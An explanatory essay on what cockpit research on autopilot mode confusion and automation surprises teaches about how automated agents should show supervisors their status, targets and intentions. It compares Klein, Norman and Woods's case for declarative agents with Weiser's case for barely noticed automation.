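# Showing supervisors an automated agent's status, targets and intentions: what puzzled pilots learned from the autopilot

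## How pilots supervise an autopilot, and the questions they were left asking

An airliner's autopilot is an automated agent, a machine that pursues a target for some time without step-by-step commands. The target is a value or state, such as an altitude, speed or heading. Pilots of modern airliners spend much of each flight supervising the autopilot. They set its task, watch it, and step in if it goes wrong. To do this, they need to know what it is doing, what its target is, what it can still do and what it will do next.

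From the 1980s onwards, researchers who surveyed and observed airline crews found that experienced pilots were often unsure of the autopilot's status, targets and intentions, even when every component was working as designed. No other group of supervisors' confusion has been documented so fully, so the cockpit is a good place to test ideas about what an automated agent should show its supervisors.

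### Three systems, two places to give orders

Passengers use the word "autopilot" for what are usually three systems working together. The autopilot proper moves the elevator on the tail, which raises or lowers the nose, and the surfaces that bank the aircraft into a turn. The autothrottle moves the throttle levers to set engine thrust. The flight management system is a computer that stores the planned route, with heights and speeds along the way, and sends the other two systems one target after another.

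The autopilot and autothrottle divide their work differently at different times in a flight. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000), which an independent safety body wrote for airline crews, explains that the combined system can hold airspeed in two ways. Sometimes the elevator holds a vertical path, say a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, while the throttles control the speed. At other times the throttles hold a fixed thrust, or sit at idle, and the elevator controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The aircraft then descends as steeply as it must to keep its speed, with no set rate of descent. A pilot who confuses the two arrangements can see the right airspeed on the display and still misjudge where the aircraft will be in a minute.

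A setting of this kind, which determines what the machine controls and how it interprets an input, is called a mode. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to a count by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008).

Pilots give the machine its targets in two places. For the next few minutes, they use the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons. They dial in a heading, altitude, airspeed or vertical speed with the knobs and use the buttons to select the mode that will achieve it. For the longer term, they type the route into a control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen. Each pilot has one. If they then engage the navigation modes, the aircraft can follow the whole programme without further intervention. Crews can also combine the two methods, for example by letting the computer steer along the route while they manage the descent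 from the panel.

Entering a target does not by itself make the autopilot act on it. The human-factors researchers Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe several pilots who entered a new target without engaging a mode to reach it and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots were treating the machine like a human co-pilot, who would have understood what they wanted.

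The crew gets information about the autopilot from several places. Windows on the panel show the numbers the pilot has dialled in. A map display draws the programmed route. Pages on the control display unit hold the targets that come from the flight plan, and pilots complained to Sarter and Woods that some of these were hard to find. The mode annunciator, a row of short text labels on the pilot's main display, shows the active modes and those waiting to take over. To fully understand what the autopilot is doing, a pilot has to read the labels, find the numbers that go with them, and remember what each mode does with those numbers.

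### One ordinary descent

Suppose the autopilot is holding an aircraft at 10,000 feet when a controller clears it to descend to 6,000. The pilot turns the altitude knob until the window reads 6,000, but the aircraft stays at 10,000 feet because the active mode is still altitude hold. The pilot then selects vertical speed mode and dials in a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, and the aircraft starts to descend.

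Holding a vertical speed doesn't stop the descent at 6,000 feet, so something else has to. According to *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the altitude mode generally arms itself once the pilot has selected a different altitude and activated vertical speed. An armed mode is not yet active but will take over automatically when a condition is met, in this case when the aircraft nears the selected altitude. Manufacturers display this differently. On one current system, according to Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)*, a white "ALTS" label shows that altitude capture is armed.

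About two and a half minutes later, the aircraft nears 6,000 feet and the capture mode becomes active without any action from the pilot. Its label moves from the annunciator's armed field to the active field. Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* specifies that the label appears there in inverse green and black for ten seconds. The nose comes up, the aircraft levels off, and altitude hold takes over again, making three modes from the pilot's one selection.

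Changes like these are indirect mode changes, which the autopilot makes without an immediately preceding command. The pilot wanted these ones, but 28 of the pilots whom Sarter and Woods surveyed described being surprised by mode changes they had not commanded. The most common case was a safety reversion. If a climb or descent is so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to one that protects the speed. The rate of climb or descent can then change dramatically with no action by the crew.

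Even the ordinary capture can confuse a pilot. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, retell a case from a NASA simulator study in which an airline crew was climbing to 5,000 feet. The captain had set that altitude, and the capture had armed. A little above 4,000 feet the autopilot went into its capture mode. The armed label went blank, as it should, and the active label changed to match. A tenth of a second later the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to climb faster. This would have changed only the climb if the capture had still been armed, but because the capture was already under way, turning the wheel cancelled it. Nothing remained to stop the aircraft at 5,000 feet, and it passed through that altitude at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, then pressed the altitude hold button and switched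 off the autothrottle. The aircraft levelled off about 500 feet too high.

Turning the wheel was a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the machine is in another. The "oops" marks the automation surprise, the moment when a supervisor finds that the machine is not doing what he or she believed its settings called for. (Some researchers use "mode error" more broadly. Wiener, Chute and Moses (1999), in *Transition to Glass*, also count choosing an unsuitable mode and failing to notice that the machine has changed mode. The narrower sense is handier here, because it keeps the mistaken action apart from the misunderstanding behind it.)

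The captain's explanation was wrong. The capture had armed and then started, and the captain had switched it off. Rushby and colleagues trace the mistake to a mental model, the working idea of a machine that a person uses to predict its behavior. A pilot might reasonably suppose that a capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft arrives or someone disarms it. That model has two relevant conditions, capture on and capture off. The real system had a third, a capture in progress, in which the same wheel had a different effect. Most of the time, a pilot could fly with the simpler model without discovering the third condition.

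The timing makes it hard to blame the display alone. Nobody could have read the new label in a tenth of a second, but the aircraft still had most of 1,000 feet to climb, which takes more than ten seconds even at 4,000 feet per minute. The annunciator showed no capture armed or in progress for all that time, yet the crew discovered the problem from the altitude.

### Wiener's study of Boeing 757 crews

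In 1979, while committees of the US Congress were asking whether cockpit automation had a "down side", NASA asked its Ames Research Center to examine the question. Earl Wiener, a professor at the University of Miami, was one of the two people who took on the work, and a series of field studies of airline crews followed. The best known is Wiener (1989), *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*. A "glass cockpit" has computer-drawn screens in place of many of the traditional dials.

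The three-year study followed crews at two US airlines who were flying the Boeing 757, then an advanced aircraft. It covered their training, errors, workload and general attitude to automation. Volunteers filled in questionnaires in 1986 and again in 1987, rating their agreement with 36 statements on a five-point scale. By the second round, the median pilot already had 1,100 hours of experience on the aircraft.

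Two of the statements became famous. About 55% of pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that things still happened in its automation that surprised them, while only about 20% agreed that there were still modes and features of the flight management system they did not understand.

If a fifth of pilots have gaps in their knowledge but over half are still being surprised, then either many pilots who understand the modes lose track of them in flight, or many understand less than they think. Sarter and Woods lean somewhat towards the second explanation. They point out that people often overestimate how well they know a device, especially when its display shows little that would correct them. A questionnaire cannot settle which explanation is right, since it records only what pilots believe about their own understanding.

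Wiener found that the crews were still enthusiastic about flying the 757, but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. He later summarized the work in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, adding that the equipment was highly reliable and worked "as advertised". So the surprises cannot be attributed to unreliable equipment or to pilots who preferred the older instruments.

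Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them and 45% that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods call this basically a replication of Wiener, which seems fair for the first statement but is generous for the second, where the share who agreed was more than double Wiener's. Inexperience may be part of the reason, since 72% of pilots who had never flown a glass cockpit before reported surprises, against 42% of those who had, though only 19 pilots were in the second group. The sample also calls for caution, because about 85% of the 887 pilots surveyed did not answer, and a questionnaire that asks for stories of surprising automation will tend to attract people who have one to tell.

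*Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, 1999) reused 15 of Wiener's statements, lightly reworded, in a larger survey a decade after his. It received 562 usable replies from pilots of the 757 and the similar 767 at a different US airline. These pilots had a median of 2,570 hours on type, more than twice the experience of Wiener's pilots. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement, the statement about surprises still averaged 3.37, slightly below the level in Wiener's study. The statement that automation helps to get the job done scored highest, at 3.84. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and more confidence about which mode they were in. Total flying hours showed no similar pattern, which suggests that pilots learn the automation by using it and that skill from older aircraft does not carry over.

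Practice helps, but the automation still surprises pilots. These surveys don't measure how often, so a pilot who is surprised once a year and one who is surprised every week can both tick "agree".

### What the pilots asked

Wiener said three questions were the most commonly asked in glass cockpits: What is it doing? Why did it do that? What will it do next? Wiener was summarizing what crews reported, and nobody had counted how often they asked each question. Sarter and Woods added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

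*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) expanded the list again with paraphrases of remarks the two researchers had heard in their own investigations. Some of the additions were about control more than knowledge. Pilots wanted to know how to stop the machine from doing what it was doing, or were sure there was a way to get what they wanted from it but could not think of it. One addition was a complaint, "Stop interrupting me while I am busy," and another was a warning, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

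These differ from the questions that pilots are supposed to be able to answer. The Flight Safety Foundation lists three: what did I tell the aircraft to do, is it doing that, and what did I plan for it to do next? All three are about the pilot's own instructions. They would be enough if the autopilot did nothing but carry out the last instruction. But in the descent to 6,000 feet, the pilot's instructions include an altitude and a rate of descent, not the capture mode. To expect that mode, the pilot has to know how the autopilot works. *Wiener (1989)*, a UC San Diego lecture slide on the study, makes the same point about Wiener's questions, which is that pilots must construct the answers from their mental models.

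In one report from the 737-300 survey, a crew had programmed a descent from a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet, but air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000, and they had not changed the entry in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft did not go down, although all the automatic systems were engaged and nothing had broken. By the time the pilots had worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent, the aircraft was well above its planned path, and the computer took it down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain that path. This set off an alert at air traffic control and pushed the airspeed up to its maximum limit. Eight other pilots in the survey described descents that failed to start.

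### When surprises are likely

Woods and Sarter argue that such surprises are most likely when three conditions combine: the machine acts without direction from a human immediately beforehand, the human's mental model has gaps, and feedback about the machine's present and future behaviour is weak.

The first condition arose as the technology developed. Early automated systems had few modes and changed them only when the operator did something. A modern flight management system also changes mode when it reaches a target or detects that the aircraft is leaving its safe limits. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can therefore go wrong by doing nothing, because the aircraft carries on through its programme, whereas in older systems the confusion did no harm until the pilot pressed something.

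Pilots' mental models of the autopilot can have many gaps. The Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World found that some pilots wrongly believed all vertical navigation modes take their altitude targets from the flight plan. Several pilots told Sarter and Woods that they had reached the start of a planned descent and stayed level because they had forgotten to lower the altitude set in the panel window, which overrode the plan. Training taught them the routine procedures, but several who could describe the system's normal behaviour could not apply that knowledge in unusual situations.

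Feedback can be weak even when no data are missing. Sarter and Woods accept that everything a pilot needs may be somewhere in the cockpit, but they object that the pilot must find it, put it together and work out what it implies at the busiest moments of the flight. A label reading ALTS, for example, names a mode, but the pilot has to remember that this mode will soon take over and what will then happen to the vertical speed. Several pilots in the survey by Hutchins and colleagues wrote in the margin that they did not always check the annunciator and knew they should. According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, when it flies past an altitude or fails to start down, and by then there may be little time to recover.

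Much of the argument depends on the three conditions occurring together. In the ordinary descent, the machine changes mode by itself without harm because the pilot expects the change and can see that it has happened. A pilot who didn't expect the change might still notice it on a good display, and a well-informed pilot might manage without the display. This explanation is plausible and fits the cases, but Woods and Sarter drew it from surveys, training sessions, simulator flights and incident reports. They did not run an experiment that removed one condition at a time, so we can't tell from their list which of the three would be most worth fixing.

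People in the industry told Woods and Sarter different things about what needed fixing. Some designers denied that there was much to fix. They said the system had "performed as designed" and blamed erratic humans. Those who did see a problem pointed towards three responses. A pilot who asks how the machine got into this mode wants it to show more, and the first response is to build agents that display their status, their targets and their next move. A pilot who wants it to stop interrupting is asking for nearly the opposite, and a second school of design holds that good automation should demand as little attention as possible. Training managers said that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to learn than the airlines had time to teach, which suggests a third response of simplifying the logic and improving training rather than changing the display.

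## The case for agents that declare what they are doing and will do next

An autopilot already holds, in some form, most of the information pilots ask about, so one response is to have it show more. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) make the fullest argument for this in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. One of the four researchers, David Woods, had studied automation surprises with Nadine Sarter. They started with the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of how two people hold a conversation and arrived at a set of requirements for automated agents.

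The argument is that people who work together have to predict each other, and to do that they need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and maintain. With a human partner, people can fill many gaps by imagining themselves in the other's place, but this doesn't work with a machine. The machine therefore has to make its status and intentions obvious.

### Why partners need to predict each other

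Klein and colleagues call an activity joint when the parties intend to work together and what each one does depends on what the other does. By this definition, two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. A pilot and an autopilot do depend on each other in this way. Whether it is safe to turn the vertical speed wheel depends on what the autopilot is doing, and turning it affects what the autopilot does next.

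A two-car convoy shows why prediction matters. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so a third person arranges for him to follow Alice, but neither driver is sure what the other has agreed to. When Alice turns down several side streets, Bob may decide she is lost and give up, leaving her to circle back and look for him. Or Bob may make one wrong turn, and Alice may conclude he now knows the way and drive off.

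Both act reasonably on what they believe about the other, but they lack a Basic Compact, Klein and colleagues' term for a (usually unspoken) agreement to support coordination. Partners in such an agreement try to be predictable, repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and tell the others before they drop out of the task.

An autopilot can stop performing a task with little announcement. In the NASA simulator climb to 5,000 feet, the captain cancelled the altitude capture by turning the wheel, and the annunciator then showed no capture armed or in progress. If a human co-pilot had agreed to level off and was no longer going to, the captain would expect the co-pilot to say so.

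There is a little evidence that people volunteer this kind of information when their work is interdependent. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a pilot study in *Coactive Design* in which twelve people, in teams of various sizes, searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. Players could see only the room they were in, but they could talk freely. About 60% of what they said concerned their progress and the blocks' locations, although they could have finished without telling each other where the blocks were. This share grew as the required order became more complicated. All the players were human, so the study doesn't show whether a machine would help by doing the same.

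### Why guessing works with people and fails with machines

A relay runner approaching a teammate shouts "stick", and the teammate reaches back for the baton. One word is enough because both runners know the routine, have followed the race so far and can see or hear how close they are. Klein and colleagues describe common ground as something that partners keep testing and repairing, so giving everyone the same facts is not enough. In an Army exercise, a brigade commander saw an important event appear on a large display that the whole staff shared, then radioed one staff member to point it out, because the display gave the commander no way to tell whether that person had noticed.

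People also predict what a colleague will do by asking themselves what they would do in the same position, and the guess is often good. Klein and colleagues cite a simulator study that Sarter and Woods ran with 18 experienced pilots to show how this fails with a machine.

A pilot in this scenario has programmed an approach to runway 24 Left, including altitude limits at several points on the way down. The controller then switches the flight to 24 Right because of an equipment failure. The limits still apply, and any human colleague would know that. But when the pilot enters the new runway into the flight management system, the system deletes every altitude limit attached to the old one. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the displays. Four of the 18 pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who did, 12 could not recover before the aircraft broke the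 limits.

Klein and colleagues conclude from failures like this that the machine should make its intentions obvious. A clear message about the deleted limits would probably have helped these pilots, but so might a computer that kept the limits, or training that drilled pilots on what a runway change erases. The first three premises establish that people need a correct model of the machine, but not that a display is the best way to get it. Klein and colleagues themselves remark that people readily hand tasks to simple mechanisms whose design is transparent. The best reason to prefer declaration is that it can report what the machine is doing on this particular flight, whereas training can only cover what it generally does.

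### Six things to declare

Klein and colleagues name six things an agent should communicate: its targets, states, capacities, intentions, changes and upcoming actions. They don't define the six separately, and some overlap, but the autopilot provides an example of each.

Targets are simple to display, but it is easy to get them wrong because the cockpit can hold two at once. When pilots surveyed by Sarter and Woods stayed level at the start of a programmed descent, the flight plan had one target altitude and the panel window had another.

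An autopilot's state is mostly its active mode. A pilot who doesn't know whether the throttles or the elevator is holding the airspeed can misjudge the descent.

An agent's capacities are what it can still manage. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot may keep the aircraft level by using more and more of its available control movement. A crew that can't see how much is left may have to take over suddenly.

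An agent that displays only its current state can leave its supervisor unaware that the state has changed. After a safety reversion, the annunciator shows the new mode correctly, but a pilot who looks a minute later can't tell from the label that the mode changed recently. Garmin's temporary inverse colours mark the change, but only for a pilot who looks before they disappear.

Intentions and upcoming actions are the hardest pair to separate. One workable reading treats the intention as the plan the agent is working through and the upcoming action as the next step in it. For example, the altitude limits in the runway study were part of the plan, while an armed altitude capture, shown by a white label, is a next step.

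In the runway study the aircraft was no longer going to stay within the limits, and in the NASA climb it was no longer going to level off. In each case the display showed this by leaving something out. A designer could satisfy the list of six by labelling everything the agent is going to do and still leave the crew to discover cancelled actions from a blank space.

### Norman's two captains

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had reached a similar conclusion fifteen years earlier through a thought experiment in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). He asks the reader to imagine that a captain hands control to the autopilot and something then starts to go wrong with the aircraft. The autopilot corrects for the problem, so the crew will notice it only by chance.

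If the captain hands control to the first officer, who flies by hand, the flying is just as automatic for the captain as before. But when the same fault develops, the first officer will probably say, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more," and wonder aloud what is happening. That remark is enough to make the captain look for the fault, even if the first officer doesn't understand it.

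Engineers describe a control loop as a desired state, a means of moving towards it, and feedback on how the actual state compares with the desired one. A common complaint in the 1980s was that automation had taken people "out of the loop". Norman agreed that it had, but argued that the harm came from the missing feedback. The captains in both stories handed over control, but the second was better off, which suggests that handing over control was not itself the trouble.

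Norman also described a real case in which feedback was missing but automation was not the cause. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, after the captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no reply, but was not alarmed because this captain hardly ever replied.

The crash supports Norman's claim that people can fall out of the loop without any automation. It gives less support to the other half of his argument, in which a human partner speaks up. Norman quotes a United Airlines simulator study in which captains feigned a subtle incapacitation during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew member needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem. So the first officer who speaks up in Norman's thought experiment represents a good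 crew, and plenty of real crews fall short. Norman planned to run the thought experiment as a formal study, but in the paper he assumes its outcome, which is plausible.

Norman says designers leave out feedback to the crew because the automation doesn't need it. A designer asked for a device that keeps the wings level has finished the job when the wings stay level. Feedback becomes important only when the device meets a situation it can't handle, and nobody may be thinking about that at the design stage.

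Supplying this feedback is also hard. An ordinary autopilot compares the aircraft's state with the target and corrects the difference. To report that it was correcting more than usual, it would have to keep track of its corrections and detect a trend. Norman thought that any competent programmer could arrange this for a known problem, such as a growing fuel imbalance, but that nobody knew how to do it for problems no one had anticipated. Nor did anyone know how to make a machine comment as a colleague would, without nagging.

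Norman therefore concluded that existing automation was intelligent enough to take over the work but not to cope with every abnormality or report sensibly on what it was doing. He thought designers could solve this by making it either more or less intelligent.

Later researchers have at least made the simpler kinds of reporting precise. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) builds on an existing programming language for software agents that pursue goals by choosing among plans. In that language, an agent discarded a task once it could make no more progress on it, so a person could not tell whether the task had succeeded or failed. The paper adds four task labels: pending, active, success and failure.

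Archibald and colleagues also added an estimate of progress, which divides the agent's position in its current plan by the length of the plan. An agent on the third of four steps shows 75%. If that step fails and the agent switches to a five-step plan with two steps already completed, the figure drops to 40%. The estimate is based on steps, not time, so a supervisor can't use it to judge how long to wait. In their example, a drone with a faulty engine lands, and the belief that it has parked triggers a message giving its position to its human teammate. They verified by computer that the labels and messages appear when they should. The study had no human users, and the rule for alerting the teammate covers a condition that the programmer specified in advance, a kind of case Norman already considered easy.

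### Being able to see and being able to steer

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) ask for agents that are both observable and directable. Observability lets users see what an agent is doing and will do next, in relation to the process it controls. Directability lets them redirect it fluently when they see a need to intervene. Without directability, a pilot who saw the autopilot heading for the wrong altitude would have to either let the error happen or switch the whole system off.

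Seeing what an agent is doing and being able to redirect it are each of limited use without the other. The captain in the NASA climb could redirect the autopilot instantly with a wheel, but used it in the mistaken belief that the capture was still armed. The runway study may show the opposite problem, since 12 pilots realized at some point that the limits had gone and still could not restore them in time. The result doesn't show whether they noticed too late or the system took too long to reprogram, and those two faults would need different fixes.

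Directability also requires that people can change part of an agent's behaviour and keep the rest, which an off switch doesn't allow. Pilots were asking for this when they told Woods and Sarter that they were sure there was a way to get what they wanted from the machine but couldn't think of it. Klein and colleagues discuss one method, governing agents by policies. A policy is an explicit limit on what an agent may do, and people can change it while the agent is running without rewriting the agent's code. Because something outside the agent enforces the limit, a faulty agent can't bypass it. Policies also make agents easier to predict, since supervisors no longer have to consider actions they have ruled out.

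### Legible and predictable behaviour

So far "predictable" has meant two things. A pilot who asks what the autopilot is doing sees an action and wants to know its goal, while a pilot who asks what it will do next may know the goal and want to know the next action. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish the two for robots that reach for objects. They call motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

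The two can conflict, and the mathematics shows why. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect a robot to be efficient. Each path has a cost, such as its length, and a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. For an observer who knows the goal:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of the path)

∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(−x) shrinks quickly as x grows, from 1 when x is 0 to about 0.37 when x is 1. The most predictable path is the most efficient one.

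An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason the other way, from the part of the path already visible:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−[cost so far + least cost from here to the goal]) ÷ exp(−least cost from the start to the goal)

A goal is probable if the movement so far would be a sensible way to reach it. P(goal) on the right is how likely the observer thought that goal was before the movement began.

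Suppose a robot hand faces two cups. Both are 12 units ahead, one 5 units to the left and the other 5 to the right, so each is 13 units away in a straight line. A path's score is its length, and a lower score is better. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, but the observer starts out thinking both cups are equally likely targets.

If the hand goes straight to the right-hand cup, it has 10.4 units left after the first 2.6, a total of 13. Going to the left-hand cup from the same point would make the total about 13.9. With these totals, the second expression gives a probability of 72% for the right-hand cup. Suppose instead that the hand first swings out to the right, so that after 2.6 units it is 2.4 to the right of where it started and only 1 ahead. The totals become about 13.9 for the right-hand cup and 15.9 for the left, and the observer can be 88% sure that the hand is going to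 the right-hand cup. But this path is 0.9 units longer than the straight one, and an observer who knew the goal all along would find it only about 40% as probable.

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found in user studies that exaggerating a robot's movement made its goal easier to infer, but only up to a limit. Beyond that, observers became confused and less confident about the goal.

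Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, then tried both kinds of motion on 18 people who were filling tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup while the person worked out which cup it was and gathered the matching ingredients. People identified the right cup 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion when the cups were close together, but the type of motion made no difference when they were far apart. Legible motion did not make the whole task significantly faster, partly because some people who had guessed early looked back at the robot to make sure.

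Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, even though the other motion was designed to be the predictable one. When 16 people in an online follow-up only had to say which motion matched their expectations, about 70% of the choices went to the predictable one. People seem to remember a movement as expected if it helped them, which is a reason for some caution about supervisors' own reports of how predictable an agent is.

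An airliner can't swing wide to show its target altitude, and trying to wouldn't help in a case like the NASA climb, where the aircraft could either level off at 5,000 feet or keep going. Both call for the same path until the aircraft is nearly at 5,000 feet. In the second expression the climb fits both equally well, so the probabilities stay where the pilot's earlier belief had put them. The crew believed the aircraft would capture the altitude, and its movement could not have corrected them until it was almost too late. Where behaviour can't be legible, the system has to state its target explicitly. The pilot still needs to know how the current mode will fly the aircraft to that target.

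### Is an autopilot a teammate?

These ideas borrow heavily from human teams, and the computer scientist William Clancey objected to that. As Klein and colleagues report his objection, the interaction between people and machines is too shallow to be called teamwork. In his view, true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets a participant have a project of its own, beyond a job or a task. He preferred to call such machines assistants.

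Klein and colleagues concede that no automation that existed in 2004 or was expected soon could enter fully into a Basic Compact. At best, they say, a future agent might take part as a young child does, literal-minded and bad at anticipating. They still use the language of teamwork because it may help designers build machines that cause fewer surprises. They also warn against copying people slavishly, as if aeroplanes had to flap their wings because birds do.

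This reply seems good enough to support their conclusion. A supervisor needs to know what an assistant is doing for the same practical reasons as with a teammate, and the runway study doesn't depend on whether the computer had a project of its own. The objection is a bigger problem for the Basic Compact. A machine that can't take on an obligation can't breach one, so the duty to give notice has to fall on its designers. Clancey's point also strengthens the third premise, because the less a machine resembles a colleague, the less a pilot can learn by imagining what a colleague would do.

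Klein and colleagues also admit that more adaptable agents are less predictable. This concession is more awkward for their case, because they want agents that adjust to the people they work with. An operator may be reluctant to settle into a way of working with an agent that keeps changing how it works. Policies can limit how much an agent's behaviour varies, but some researchers were already designing agents whose policies would adjust automatically to circumstances. The supervisor would then have to keep track of the changing limits as well.

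The more ambitious of Norman's two remedies, an autopilot intelligent enough to comment on any abnormality, has the same difficulty. It would be a more complicated machine, with more behaviour for its pilots to understand. Johnson and Vera (2019) similarly argue that the need for collaborative skills grows with the intelligence of the system. If they are right, each gain in capability will give the designer more to declare. Norman's other remedy, making the automation less intelligent, would reduce what the supervisor needs to be told.

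## The case for automation that is barely noticed

Klein and colleagues remark that their demand for agents that reveal their status and intentions contradicts the advice developers sometimes hear to build systems that are "barely noticed". They cite nobody for this advice, so any fuller version of the case for it has to be a reconstruction.

The best support for automation that is barely noticed comes from Mark Weiser, a computer scientist who argued that good tools disappear. Donald Norman also wanted an invisible computer, as well as a more informative autopilot, and cockpit designers keep indicator lights off while everything is normal. Klein and colleagues may not have had any of these in mind, but Weiser argued directly against machines that act as assistants, and he used a cockpit to explain why.

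### Tools that disappear into use

Weiser ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, the Californian research centre whose staff had invented the windows on modern computer screens. He thought personal computers took up far too much of their users' attention. "The most profound technologies are those that disappear," he wrote in 1991, in *The Computer for the 21st Century*.

Weiser's main example was writing. People take in the name on a street sign without noticing that they are reading. They stopped noticing electric motors too. Around 1900 a typical factory had a single engine, which drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Then motors became cheap and small enough for every tool to have its own, and later for one machine to contain many. The shop manual of a typical car listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids (electromagnets that move a part, such as a door lock).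 Weiser wrote that a driver who paid close attention might be able to tell when one of them started, but that there would be no point in doing so.

Weiser gave a psychological explanation for the disappearance, which is that people stop being aware of anything they have learned well enough. This fits the street sign better than the motors, which drivers never learned about. The difference matters in a cockpit, where a pilot may give a display little thought because years of practice have made reading it effortless, or may give the autopilot little thought because it shows almost nothing. An observer could easily confuse the two cases until something went wrong.

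Weiser (1993) argued in *The World is not a Desktop* that a good tool doesn't intrude on its user's consciousness. People wearing glasses look at the world rather than the lenses, and a blind man tapping a cane feels the street. Weiser added that tools become invisible only in use, usually after practice. He could still use text-editing commands that he had long been unable to recall consciously.

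### A co-pilot or a better aeroplane

In the early 1990s many computer scientists hoped to build software assistants, which they called intelligent agents. In *Open House*, Weiser (1996) recalled arguing about them with Nicholas Negroponte in front of 700 people at the MIT Media Lab. An actor dressed as a butler illustrated Negroponte's idea by introducing the speakers and making snide remarks. Weiser found the butler fun up to a point, but also distracting and intrusive.

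Weiser's complaint was mostly about attention. In the 1993 essay he pointed out that keeping a team of people running smoothly, even a team of two, takes a lot of time and attention. A computer that its user has to talk to and give orders to would take the same. Klein and colleagues accept that coordination takes a lot of effort and want partners to keep that effort down, but they still start from the human team, which Weiser thought was the wrong model.

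Weiser gave his cockpit example in *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, a set of slides from October 1992. Designers who want to help a pilot fly could build something like a co-pilot, which watches the aircraft's systems, offers advice and answers questions. Weiser preferred to build "a simpler, better airplane", in which the controls, displays, windows and seats together make the pilot more capable and no single part is the expert.

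If another aircraft is on a collision course, the artificial co-pilot calls out, "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser's cockpit instead presents the surrounding airspace continuously in the background, so the pilot already has a sense of it and would be as unlikely to fly into another aircraft as to try to walk through a wall.

Weiser didn't say what this background display would look like, and making other aircraft as easy to avoid as walls is a high standard. Walls are close and stationary, and people have practiced avoiding them since they learned to walk. Airliners now have a collision-avoidance system that provides both kinds of help. It shows nearby aircraft on a display, and if one comes dangerously close, a voice tells the pilot to climb or descend. The display can help prevent some emergencies, but a pilot with only seconds to act may be better off being told what to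 do.

Weiser listed problems with his own position. He admitted that a good butler is also invisible, and that an agent might be the better model for some jobs, such as filtering information. Sloan (2025), in *Eyeballs, not assistants*, preferred Weiser's slides to every pitch for an AI agent and singled out his suggestion that computers should be more like eyeballs and hands, things we are unaware of.

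### When the unnoticed thing can stop working

The main difficulty in applying Weiser's advice to an autopilot is that an autopilot, unlike an eyeball, pursues a target of its own. A writer never has to wonder what a pencil will do next, because it does nothing unless the writer moves it. But an autopilot changes mode by itself and can hand the aircraft back to the crew, who then need to know what condition the aircraft is in.

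Failures in Weiser's favourite tools are also easy to notice. *Building Invisible Interfaces*, his slides for a 1994 talk, lists a broken pencil and a car that needs a tune-up among things that draw attention to themselves. He meant them as examples of bad technology, but they also show why a writer can safely ignore a good pencil, since a writer notices a broken point at once and loses only a few seconds. An autopilot, however, can correct for a growing fault, and the crew may notice nothing until the autopilot can correct no further.

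In *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit*, Norman called such machines "strong silent types", comparing them with the uncommunicative captain in the Cape Cod crash. By the time he wrote, airlines were training captains to talk to their crews and treat them as a team. He complained that the designers of cockpit equipment had assumed this lesson was only for people.

IDEO's recent essay *The Ambient Revolution*, by a designer who has turned Weiser's ideas into a set of principles, applies those ideas to AI. It recommends designing for the 99% of the time when technology should work alongside people, not for the 1% when it needs prominent attention. Its examples are a coffee shop's air conditioning, which nobody notices while it works, and a parking system that charges drivers automatically and contacts them only if there is a problem.

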